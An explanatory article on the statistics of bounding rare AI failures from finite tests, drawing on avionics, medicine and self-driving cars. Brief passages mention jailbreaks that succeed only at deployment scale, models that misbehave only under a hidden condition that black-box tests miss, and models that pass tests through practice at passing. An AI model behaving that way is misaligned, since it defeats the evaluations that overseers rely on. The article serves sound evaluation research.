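# Estimating and bounding rare failures of AI models

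## What a finite test can say about a rare failure

Estimating rare failures means working out, from a limited number of tests, how often an AI system will go wrong in use. Some failures, such as a language model giving working instructions for a poison once in a million conversations, are too rare for ordinary testing to show reliably. Aircraft engineers, surgeons and drug regulators faced this problem first, and much of the mathematics comes from them. The gap between the number of tests and the number of uses is unusually wide for AI. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

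Suppose a model answers 1,000 test queries without a failure and will then answer a billion queries a day. Its failure rate, p, is the probability that one use (here a query, elsewhere a mile or an hour) ends in the failure under study. It depends on the deployment distribution, which is the mix of inputs and conditions in real use. Reliability engineers call this the operational profile. The same model has different failure rates when schoolchildren use it for homework and when people try to break it. Testers can't observe p directly, but they can compute an upper confidence bound on it from the test data. A 95% bound comes from a fixed procedure that, over repeated tests, gives a value at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time.

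### The bound after a clean test

If a query fails with probability p, it passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Even at n = 20, the approximation gives 15%, close to the exact 14%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained it to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no serious complications, and applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The bounds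 for these series ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

After 1,000 queries with no failures, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.299%, and the rule of three gives 0.3%. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean about three million failures a day. To lower the bound to one expected failure a day, the developer would need three billion queries with no failures, which is three days of full traffic.

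Raising the confidence level lengthens a test much less than lowering the bound does. For a general error level α, the bound is about −ln(α)/n, which gives 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence for the same bound takes a test a little over twice as long, while lowering the bound from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same confidence takes a test a thousand times as long.

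To pass the test reliably, a system must also have a true failure rate well below the one its developer wants to claim. Showing a rate below one in a million takes three million queries without a failure. A model whose true rate is exactly one in a million has a 5% chance of passing, and a model with a rate of one in ten million has only a 74% chance.

The figure 3/n is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes regulatory guidance that treats it as one, using the rule to assign a frequency to side effects nobody saw in the trials. The listed frequency can therefore be higher than the real one.

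### When the test does show failures

With k failures in n queries the logic is the same. The tester looks for the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n queries fail. The equation gives the Clopper-Pearson bound, also called the "exact" binomial bound. When k = 0, the sum has a single term and the equation becomes the one above. For other values of k, software usually computes the bound as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Thulin (2013) gives this form in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. For the model in the example, the bound works out as follows.

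| Failures in 1,000 queries | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% | 10.5 million |

Observing one failure rather than none raises the upper bound on the failure rate by a little more than half. It also shows that the rate is above zero, whereas a test with no failures can't show whether the rate is zero.

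Most published error bars on language-model evaluations come from a different formula, the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. The error bar is p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ = k/n is the observed rate. If the test shows no failures, p̂ is zero and so is the width of the error bar. The formula therefore implies perfect certainty after ten clean queries as well as after ten thousand, although ten thousand are much stronger evidence. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports such zero-width intervals on a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions. Its simulations covered tests of 3 to 100 questions, with known true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

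That shortfall is an average over all success rates, and it is much larger for rates near zero. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the nominal 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. The coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. They also note that for any fixed number of trials, coverage goes to zero as the true rate p does. This happens because a test with no failures produces an interval from zero to zero, which excludes the true rate. If p is one in a million, about 99.9% of tests of 1,000 queries each show no failure.

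There is less agreement on what should replace it. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which computes the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. They consider the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval too wide, and Thulin estimates that the two-sided version adds about 1/n to the length. Bowyer and colleagues' advice is sound for comparing benchmark scores but riskier for rare failures, because shorter intervals reach their nominal coverage only on average and fall below it at some rates, including some close to zero. For example, the Jeffreys prior, a standard Bayesian choice, gives an upper bound of 0.19% after 1,000 queries without a failure. But a model that fails 0.2% of the time has about a 13.5% chance of getting through 1,000 queries without a failure, so the bound for that model is too low about 13.5% of the time,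 not the nominal 5%. Someone certifying safety should prefer the exact bound and accept the extra width.

### What it costs to measure the rate itself

A bound only caps the rate. Estimating it takes many more tests. Naive sampling means running the system on random draws from the deployment distribution and counting failures. The estimate p̂ then has variance p(1 − p)/n. Its relative error, the standard error divided by the quantity itself, is

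√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

The product np is the number of failures the tester should expect to see, so precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester collects. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives the number of queries needed for a relative error δ as n = 1/(pδ²). A relative error of 10% therefore requires np = 100, or n = 100/p. If the failure rate is one in a million, that means a hundred million queries.

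Relative error matters for rare failures because an absolute error that looks small can be much larger than the failure rate itself. With 1,000 queries and a true rate of one in a million, the standard error is about 0.003 percentage points, which is 32 times the true rate. The most likely estimate in that situation is exactly zero, as *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) points out, and an estimate of zero has a relative error of 100% however small the absolute error is.

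Bounding a failure rate at p takes about 3/p queries with no failures, and estimating a rate of p reasonably well takes about 100/p. Both numbers grow in proportion to 1/p. Butler and Finelli use this scaling in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to argue that testing alone cannot establish the low failure rates that aircraft software needs.

### Confidence is not probability

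The 95% attached to the 0.3% bound means that if the test were repeated many times, the bounds calculated this way would hold in about 95% of the repetitions. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.3%, because the calculation treats the failure rate p as a fixed unknown number and only the bound varies from test to test. Assigning a probability to the rate itself requires a prior, which is a distribution over possible values of p before the test. Bayes' rule then updates that prior using the test results.

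The two answers are often close. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives a 95% Bayesian bound of about 3/(n + 1) after a clean test. But the choice of prior can matter more than the data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before imaging. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%, and the uniform prior agrees. However, the uniform prior puts half its weight on reaction rates above 50%, which is implausible for a drug whose predecessor harmed 15 patients in 10,000. Other priors that statisticians regard as neutral give bounds from 1.8% down to nearly zero. A prior centred on the old drug's record, with only as much weight as data from 28 patients, gives 0.11%, about a sixteenth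 of the rule-of-three value.

The Bayesian view also shows how far a clean test should change an opinion. The same clean result is weaker evidence when the failure rates being compared are lower. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts for testing whether models comply with harmful requests. Suppose someone thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. A clean run on all 520 prompts cuts the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean run cuts it only to 43%. Between 0.001% and 0.0005%, the probability barely changes.

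Using an upper bound on an error rate in a further calculation can make a danger seem less likely than it is. The daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound on the false-positive rate in Bayes' rule gave a 1.8% probability that she was ill. Using the average false-positive rate under the statisticians' own prior, updated on the 13,000 negatives, gave 5.3%. The bound gave a lower probability because a positive result is weaker evidence of illness when the assumed false-positive rate is higher.

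### What the bound takes for granted

Multiplying the n pass probabilities together requires testers to draw queries independently and at random from the deployment distribution, which real evaluations often don't do. The formula still holds if some queries are riskier than others, with p as the average risk. If researchers write the prompts themselves, the bound applies only to prompts of that kind. Kaur makes a related point that a "harm rate" sounds like a property of the model but also depends on how testers elicit harm, how they score it and which attackers they imagine.

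The trials must also be independent, since a thousand rewordings of ten prompts are closer to ten trials than to a thousand. The grading must be correct, since if a grader misses half the failures, the bound should be twice as high. The system must also stay the same. If the weights or system prompt change, or a tool is added, the earlier clean queries tested a different system, and applying them to the new one requires an argument that the change was harmless. Kaur adds that passing must reflect a lasting property of the model and not practice at passing, a condition that matters particularly for trained models.

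### More uses and different uses

Deployment can show failures that testing missed for two quite separate reasons, and Jones and colleagues are careful to keep them apart. One is scale. If p is one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of showing a failure, while a day of a billion queries produces about 1,000 of them. The testers made no mistake and the users did nothing new. In general, if query i has its own probability p_i of producing the failure, the chance of at least one failure across N queries is

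1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_N)

which creeps towards 1 as N grows even when every p_i is tiny. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of the same research, gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, that fails in thousands of attempts and succeeds after a million.

The other is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of the test and those of deployment. Suppose that 1% of real queries arrive in a language the test left out, and that the model fails on one in ten of them. That is a failure rate of 0.1% across all queries, or a million failures a day. A billion more test queries without that language would reveal none of these failures and would only tighten the bound on the failure rate under test conditions. Data from a beta test can narrow the difference, as Jones and colleagues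 note, but not for changes that come later. Their forecasting method addresses only scale and assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

Anyone who wants a bound below 3/n without running more tests has to add an assumption, and the approaches differ in which one they add. Bayesian assessors count evidence from before the test, such as how engineers built the system, and must defend the prior they use to represent it. Specialists in rare-event simulation steer their runs towards failure and then correct the estimate for that steering, which assumes that the simulator is faithful and that the search misses no important way of failing. Forecasters who extrapolate from the worst cases seen assume that risk keeps following the same curve beyond the last data point. Researchers who estimate failure from a model's internal activity replace that activity with a simpler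 mathematical description and assume that the description stays accurate where failures happen. Stress testers don't estimate the rate, but they assume that the hard conditions they choose include the ones that matter.

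## The case that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates

Aviation regulators ask for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from the critical systems of a civil airliner. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't extravagant. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. But they concluded that even if complex software met the target, nobody could show this before the aircraft entered service. Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion that year.

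### How long the test would take

Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure μ satisfies

1 − e^(−10/μ) = 10^−9

so μ is about 10^10 hours. A test that runs n copies at once, and replaces each copy that fails, takes μr/n hours on average to produce r failures. The wait for a single failure is as follows.

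| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fault-tolerant flight computers are expensive, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. A single failure is also weak evidence. Suppose the testers want to distinguish this system from one that fails ten times as often, and they accept a 5% risk of rejecting the good one. If they stop at the first failure, they will pass the bad system more than half the time. To reduce that to one or two percent, they must wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

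### Why debugging doesn't rescue the claim

Developers fix the failures they find, so the failure rate falls during testing. Reliability growth models fit a curve to that fall and use it to predict the rate after the latest fix. If the curve is accurate, a developer could claim a much lower rate than any measured directly in testing.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier NASA-sponsored experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.077% after its sixth. The failure rates fall roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with each fix cutting the rate by about three quarters. Flight software that handles ten inputs a second processes 360,000 in a 10-hour mission, so the mission target becomes 2.78 × 10^−15 failures per input. The line drops below that rate after 23 fixes.

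But someone has to see a bug before fixing it. On the same line, the 23rd bug appears about once in 10^14 inputs, so at a tenth of a second per input, the average wait for it is 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. This calculation is generous because it assumes that the line stays straight for eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data.

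Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test records from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing tends to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining bugs cause failures less often and fixing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug that is worse than the old one, and testing can rule that out only with another long run without a failure.

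Butler and Finelli argue that redundancy doesn't overcome the limits of testing either, because the whole gain depends on versions failing independently, and testing can't establish independence at such low failure rates. When three separately written versions of a program vote on every answer, the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each version has a failure rate of one in a million and failures are independent, the system's rate is about 3 × 10^−12. Suppose instead that each version fails once in 100,000 hours. With independent failures, any two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, a thousand times worse, a century of testing would still probably show no joint failure.

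### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a long run without failures says about the future. Let λ be the unknown failure rate per hour. The probability of no failure in t₀ hours is e^(−λt₀). With a flat, or uniform, prior on λ, Bayes' rule makes the posterior density proportional to that same expression. Scaling it so that it integrates to one gives

p(λ | no failure in t₀) = t₀ e^(−λt₀)

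To find the chance of surviving a further t hours, average e^(−λt) over this posterior:

∫ (from 0 to ∞) e^(−λt) t₀ e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the tester must first observe a billion hours without a failure.

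If a model has answered n test queries without a failure, and we start from a uniform prior on its failure rate, the chance that it also answers the next m without a failure is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). By this formula, a model that has passed 1,000 test queries and then receives a billion queries in a day has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through that day without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that a flat prior is unrealistically pessimistic, since engineers usually know something about what they have built. But they show how much an assessor would have to know before the test. Suppose a system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it runs for 1,000 hours in testing without failing. One prior that just meets the requirement after this test already gave the system a 46% chance before it. Nearly all of the assessor's confidence therefore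 comes from the prior, which someone has to justify.

Nearly two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, stood by their main conclusion. Requirements had become stricter: the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail less than once in a billion demands, compared with one in ten million for Sizewell B. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but they argued that as test length becomes less of an obstacle, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test rig behaves like the real plant and whether the program that checks the answers is right. They also said their earlier argument had been misread. Other authors credited them with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, which they never proposed, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone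 can pay for. Some people had also cited their argument as a reason to certify software without any numbers. They thought it was instead a reason to use numbers, because regulators should know if a calculation shows weak grounds for confidence.

### Miles on the road

Self-driving cars brought the argument to machine learning. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, started from the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To bound a fleet's rate at that level with 95% confidence, the cars must drive n miles without a death, where

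n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need twelve and a half years to drive about 275 million miles.

Measuring the rate takes much more driving. If the fleet has x deaths, the 95% interval extends about 1.96/√x of the estimate to either side. For that margin to be 20%, x must be (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human rate, the fleet would have to drive 96/(1.09 × 10^−8), or 8.8 billion, miles to have that many deaths, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

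Most people want to know whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. If the cars are 20% safer, 5 billion miles of testing would have only a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles. Smaller improvements take longer to detect, and an improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles and nearly 10,000 years. The human rate also changes during testing. In 1994, it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

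The mileage depends heavily on which failure the testers count.

| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after a run with none | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A real 20% improvement, detected 80% of the time | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

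Google's self-driving test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, and commercial fleets have driven far more since. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't establish the rate of deaths before release, though it could in principle establish the rate of crashes.

### Newer statistics, same floor

Conformal methods are the obvious modern candidates for getting past these limits, because they make no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. They require only that the test cases and the future case be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely.

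Conformal risk control uses n calibration examples to choose a setting, such as how confident a model must be before it answers. The aim is to keep the expected loss on the next case at or below a target α. If losses run from 0 to 1 and R̂ is the average loss on the calibration examples, the rule is to take the least cautious setting for which

(n/(n + 1)) R̂ + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

*NL2RCtrl* (2026), on generating controllers from written requirements, states the rule in this form. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) generalizes it by replacing the 1 in the second term with the largest possible loss. That term counts the unseen case as a total failure, so even if the calibration examples show no loss, the left side is 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 examples, no setting qualifies for a target below 0.1%. The developer must then use the most cautious setting, which for a chatbot could mean refusing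 every question.

Prediction intervals have the same limitation. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) explain in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that a conformal interval becomes infinitely wide once α, the allowed miss rate, drops below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples. A flood forecast with an infinitely wide interval would be correct but useless. They avoid this by assuming a mathematical form for the tail of the distribution.

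The 1/(n + 1) floor is about a third of the previous section's 3/n bound, but its guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Pasche and colleagues give the distribution of the true coverage for one particular set. At α = 1/(n + 1), this distribution implies a 5% chance that the true failure rate exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is exactly the bound after n clean tests. With 1,000 examples, the failure rate averages 0.1%, but about one calibration set in twenty leaves it above 0.3%. The two methods are therefore consistent, with one giving an average failure rate and the other an upper bound.

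In practice, people use these methods with error targets well above the lowest rate they can certify. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open-weight language models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text, with targets between 5% and 40%. Kotte's version asks for 90% confidence in the particular calibration set, which requires more data. With 1,000 answers and no errors, Hoeffding's bound, the simplest of the three in the study, cannot certify an error rate below 3.9%. A bound that accounts for the low variance can certify 0.7%. Kotte also shows that a model whose error rate μ exceeds the target α must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its inputs to meet the target, whichever bound is used. For example, a model that is wrong 24% of the time must decline at least 15.6% of inputs to meet a 10% target.

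*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) generalizes this point. Suppose a model misbehaves only under a hidden condition that each test query meets with probability ε. If the number of queries times ε is around one or less, every estimate based only on outputs has an error that no analysis can remove. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't remove it either.

Current safety tests for language models are small by these standards. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, so a perfect score bounds the failure rate at one in 701. (That suite consists of multiple-choice questions, so even this bound applies to wrong choices, not harmful answers.) But Kaur argues that such tests still have value. If a model produces some harm 1% of the time, 299 prompts are enough to leave less than a 5% chance of missing it, and seven of the eight suites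 have at least that many. The sceptics' arithmetic is therefore a case only against using small tests for rare failures.

### When testing is fast and use is rare

The best-known reply is in Butler and Finelli's own paper. Let R be the time needed to test one input, K the number of inputs the system handles per hour in use, t the length of the mission in hours and P the failure probability allowed for the whole mission. The expected testing time until a system that just meets the target fails is then

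D ≈ RKt / P

If R is a tenth of a second and P is the airliner target, testing a system that handles ten inputs a second takes 1.14 million years. Testing takes 32 years at one input an hour, 16 months at one a day, and 16 days at one a month. An emergency shutdown system that rarely acts could therefore pass a meaningful test.

Butler and Finelli don't think this helps much with flight software. The tester can't choose K, slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and somebody has to check every answer. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful about small embedded programs. Ashmore's team at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory tested a control algorithm that was already in service, running 320 cases per second on each processor core. Claiming at most one failure per million uses with 99% confidence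 takes 4.61 million tests without a failure, which a 32-core machine would finish in under eight minutes at that speed. Most of the time went to the oracle, the program that decides whether each output is right. Without it, the software ran about a million cases a second, some 3,000 times as fast.

Language models have a favourable R in this formula but often an unfavourable K. Developers can send test queries in parallel, at any hour, without the crash risk of road-testing a car. For a model with few users, that may be enough. Suppose a hospital's model answers 1,000 queries a day and the hospital can accept one expected failure a year. The rule of three then requires about 1.1 million queries without a failure, which is a large but feasible test. For a model that answers a billion queries a day, the same tolerance requires 1.1 trillion. Both tests need three times as many queries as the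 model answers in a year, the period in which the operator accepts one expected failure. Cheaper queries don't make testing less expensive relative to serving users, because the cost of both falls. And if a grader must judge whether each answer is dangerous, a test query costs more than a real one.

Testers can do better if they know some of the conditions a failure requires. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines sampling with a solver that reasons about a program's code. In its example, the fault can occur only for inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of use. The solver proves the other 99.43% safe in one call, and each test in the remaining region is equivalent to 176 ordinary ones. This works for small deterministic programs with a known distribution of inputs, but a large language model doesn't have a short list of branches that a solver could prove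 safe.

For AI agents, the useful structure may lie in the task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) studies evaluations that break a dangerous task into steps and test the agent on each step separately. For a task with four steps, a small success probability p at each, and B attempts in deployment, the agent's chance of finishing is about Bp⁴ if every failure sends it back to the start. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about (Bp)⁴/24, which grows far faster with B. Suppose the agent fails all ten tests of each step, 40 tests in all. If failures send it back to the start, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, the same results support that bound for only 10 attempts.

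This conclusion is strong for only 40 tests, mostly because it relies on multiplying small probabilities together, as in the redundancy argument. The multiplication is valid only if the agent's chance of success at each step in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that the test doesn't check this. If an agent has probability p of succeeding at each step, but the same hidden circumstance determines whether it succeeds at every step, its chance of finishing a two-step task is p rather than p².

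### If faults are few and get fixed

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop (2013) uses accident figures to argue that aircraft software was far more reliable than testing alone could show. Suppose testing can support a rate of one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours for each critical system. At that rate, with 100 such systems on each aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, airlines could expect 500,000 fatal accidents annually. The actual number was about 40, from all causes.

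Bishop's explanation is that software faults, unlike worn-out parts, stop causing failures once someone fixes them. Suppose that after each failure engineers find and correct the fault with probability p_fix, and that no copy of the software runs while they try. The chance that the fault causes exactly n failures is (1 − p_fix)^(n−1) p_fix, and the mean of that distribution is 1/p_fix. With N faults, the expected number of failures over the life of the whole fleet is at most

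N / p_fix

If a system has N faults, and each failure has probability p_acc of causing an accident and p_fix of leading to a fix, the expected number of accidents is at most N p_acc / p_fix. The bound doesn't depend on the failure rate, because a fault that causes failures more often is fixed sooner, so the expected total number of failures stays the same. Bishop's avionics example has one dangerous fault, a one in ten chance of fixing it after each failure, and a one in 1,000 chance that a failure brings down the aircraft. The expected totals are then at most 10 failures and 0.01 accidents, however long the fleet flies.

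Grounding every aircraft during a repair is unrealistic, so Bishop also considers a fleet that keeps flying. In the example, a three-month delay raises the totals to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents. Bishop divides these accidents by 16 million hours of operation and gets 1.3 per billion hours, close to the aviation target. But the paper's formula for fleet growth gives only about 8 million hours in the five years it assumes, which doubles the rate to 2.7. That is still nearly 40 times lower than the rate without fixes.

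Bishop's argument requires an assessor to estimate the number of dangerous faults, the chance of a successful fix and the chance that a failure does lasting harm, rather than a tiny failure rate. Past systems can offer some evidence on all of these, but each is harder to estimate for a language model than for an autopilot. A crew reports a control failure, whereas a user who wanted instructions for making a poison and got them has no reason to complain. If the developer notices one such conversation in a thousand, a single fault causes a thousand failures on average before it is fixed, even if the repair is perfect. Bishop also assumes that a repair introduces no new faults, but retraining a model to fix one problem can change its behaviour in unrelated situations.

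Repair delays matter much more at the scale of a chatbot. Suppose one fault affects one query in a million and the model answers a billion queries a day. With Bishop's one in ten chance of a fix and no delay, the expected total is 10 failures. If the model stays online during a week of repair work, it will fail about 7,000 more times. The expected total is independent of the failure rate only if the developer switches the model off at the first failure.

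The argument does not help against a failure that is intolerable even once, because it relies on learning from failures that do little damage. It also puts more of the risk on people who use the system before its faults are found. Bishop acknowledges this and notes that safety standards and regulators did not accept such arguments. Bishop suggests using the argument as a backup to a claim that the critical code has no dangerous faults, so that if the claim is wrong, the fleet will still probably never have an accident caused by such a fault.

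## The case for counting evidence gathered before testing

Before a system is released, engineers have reviewed its design, run simulations and watched how earlier products fared. A bound such as 3/n uses none of this evidence. Bayesian inference can include it in the prior, but Littlewood and Strigini showed that nearly all of an assessor's confidence in a very low failure rate then comes from the prior. Specifying that prior fully also means assuming a good deal that the assessor doesn't know.

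### How much the shape of a prior matters

Suppose a model has answered n queries without a failure, and we want the probability that its failure rate is below one in a million. Two standard priors for the failure rate are the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. Regulatory guidance suggests the Jeffreys prior for problems of this kind.

| Clean queries | Probability under the uniform prior | Probability under the Jeffreys prior |
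|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 1 million | 63% | 84% |
| 3 million | 95% | 98.6% |

With three million queries, the choice of prior hardly matters. With a thousand, it changes the answer by a factor of 36.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that full priors are dangerous for safety claims. An engineer may be able to defend being 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. But an ordinary Bayesian calculation also requires the engineer to specify how that 80% is spread below one in a thousand and how the other 20% is spread above it. People usually pick a mathematically convenient curve. If there are many failures, the data correct a bad choice, but if there are few or none, the curve largely determines the result.

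Two priors can agree on several such statements and still require very different amounts of testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider software that must have a 99% chance of correctly handling its next 46 demands. Under a uniform prior, it needs 4,602 demands without a failure to qualify. Salako and Muhammad then look for the worst prior that assigns the same probabilities as the uniform one to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under that prior, the software needs 46,861 failure-free demands. The worst prior puts all of the top range's probability, 99.99% of the total, on a single rate of about one in 4,200. Nobody would hold such a belief, but it is consistent with the three stated probabilities.

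### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference turns that exercise into a method. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced it for conventional software. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the mathematics finds the prior that fits those statements and is least favourable to the claim. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to self-driving cars, which do sometimes fail in testing. Their assessor makes two statements about the unknown failure rate X:

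P(X ≤ ε) = θ and P(X ≥ p_l) = 1

Here ε is the engineering goal, and θ is the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the car meets it. The floor p_l is a rate that no such car could go below, since a tyre can burst however good the software is. The assessor wants to claim that X is at most p, which is less demanding than ε.

Infinitely many priors fit the two statements. The proof narrows them down in three steps:

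1. For any prior, there is another with only three points that gives the same confidence in the claim. One point lies at or below ε, one between ε and p, and one above p.
2. Moving the middle point's weight to the top point always lowers confidence, because rates between ε and p satisfy the claim. The assessor said nothing about how the weight above ε is divided, so the worst prior leaves the middle empty.
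3. The two remaining points go where they hurt the claim most. The chance of n clean miles, (1 − x)^n at failure rate x, falls as x rises. The lower point therefore sits at ε, the top of its range. The upper point sits just above p, where a car that breaks the claim has its best chance of a clean run.

Bayes' rule then gives the confidence c that the rate is at most p after n clean miles:

c = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

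Every other prior that fits the two statements gives at least this much. Dividing c by 1 − c puts the equation in terms of odds:

c/(1 − c) = θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]^n

and solving for n, with ε and p both small, gives

n ≈ ln[ (c/(1 − c)) / (θ/(1 − θ)) ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues take p to be the human death rate of 1.09 × 10^−8 per mile and set ε a hundred times lower. A target of 95% is equivalent to odds of 19 to 1. If θ is 0.9, the assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1, and n is ln(19/9)/(1.079 × 10^−8), or about 69 million miles. If θ is 0.1, the assessor starts with odds of 1 to 9, and n is ln(171)/(1.079 × 10^−8), or about 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure for the same claim was 275 million miles.

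| Confidence θ before testing | Clean miles needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.8 | 144 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million |
| 0.95 | 0 |

The comparison is loose because Kalra and Paddock's 95% is a confidence level, not a probability. Still, an assessor who starts with less than about even odds must ask for more miles than they did.

At θ = 0.9, the evidence gathered beforehand has already reduced the doubt to 10%, and the test only cuts it to 5%. When ε is far below p, the formula reduces to n ≈ 0.75/p, compared with 3/p for the rule of three. To claim a failure rate below one in a million, a chatbot's developer would need about 755,000 clean queries instead of three million. That's a useful saving, but it's a constant factor of four, and the length of the test still grows in proportion to 1/p. At θ = 0.95, the developer needs no test. So prior evidence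 of this form either shortens the test modestly or makes it unnecessary, with only a narrow range of θ in between.

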